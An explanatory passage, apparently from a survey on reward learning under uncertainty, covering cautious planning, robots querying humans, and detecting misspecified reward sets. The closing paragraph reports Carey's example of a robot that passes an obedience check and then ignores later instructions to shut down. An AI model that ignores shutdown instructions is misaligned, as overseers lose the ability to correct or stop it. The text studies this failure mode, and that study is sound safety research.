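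The result also depends on whether the robot picks one worst reward for a whole path or a separate one for each step. Picking one for each step is more cautious, and it worked much better in Lavaland. The researchers think this is because the robot considered only a sample of the possible rewards, and no single reward in the sample was likely to penalise every danger. The robot also needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward function is arbitrary. If standing still counts as zero under every reward, a very unsure robot tends to stand still. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines this kind of cautious planning with questions to the designer.

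Caution protects against an error when at least one of the rewards the agent still considers possible gives the dangerous action a low value, but not when all of them share the error. Carey's faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54 and the safe action at 1, so it would choose the risky action even if it assumed the worst case.

A robot can avoid the losses from caution by asking the human. In the shortcut example, a truthful answer is worth 2.5 per trip to the robot that maximises the average and 4.75 to the cautious one, before subtracting any loss from interrupting the human. A question is useful only if some answer would change what the robot does. A robot unsure whether w is 6 or 100 can learn a lot by asking, but it will take the long route either way.

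Sometimes a robot has to ask because it can't learn enough by watching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe one such case, in which every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose one person wants a glass on the right of the plate and another doesn't mind which side it is on. The robot starts by giving the first goal a probability of 10%. If it then sees the person put the glass on the right, the probability rises only to 18%, however rational the person is, because someone who didn't mind would have done the same half the time. Asking the person could settle it at once.

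*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends inverse reward design by having the robot query the designer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) also lets the robot choose which type of feedback to request. The robot learns penalties for side effects such as breaking a vase. It groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where earlier answers revealed mistakes. It chooses a type of feedback based on how informative it has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to give it.

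If people only approve or disapprove of actions, the robot assumes that every disapproved action causes severe harm. If they also say how serious the harm is, it can learn that breaking a vase on a carpet is less serious than breaking one on a hard floor. The method assumes that feedback is accurate, so a teammate who wrongly thinks the floor is wet would mislead the robot. A robot that asks only when the answer might change its action also never asks about something it is wrongly certain of. Carey's faulty robot would take the risky action whatever it was told about θ, so it has no reason to ask.

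### Noticing that no reward fits

A robot can also check whether any of its candidate rewards explains the feedback by inferring β together with the reward, as in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate rewards includes the distance to the table. The pushes therefore look almost random to the robot, and it infers a low β. It takes the low β as a sign that its candidate rewards don't explain the pushes, so it learns less from them.

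For instance, suppose each push chooses between two paths. One candidate reward favours the first path by 1, and the other favours the second path by 1. The person cares about something else, and chooses the first path six times and the second four times. A robot that assumes β = 2 becomes 98% sure of the first reward. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for β = 2 and β = 0 becomes 95% sure that β = 0 and only 52% sure of the first reward.

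Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm using demonstrations and physical corrections. They acknowledge that a wrong set of rewards can still explain a person's input fairly well, and the robot then mistakes the misfit for ordinary noise. This happens more often with a flexible set of rewards, and revealing the error may take a lot of varied feedback. The method also fails to detect the false belief about the wet floor, because the wrong reward explains those pushes perfectly and β stays high.

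If a robot that notices a misfit just learns less from each push, it may go on with a plan that the person is trying to change. Milli and colleagues have their robot obey instead. It follows the first ten orders and checks whether the reward that best fits each order alone would recommend the action ordered. If the robot has the right features, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In their simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when none were missing.

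Carey describes an error that this check can't catch. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the human repeatedly orders the good action, the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the check. It then starts to act on its own and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot may ignore every later instruction to shut down.
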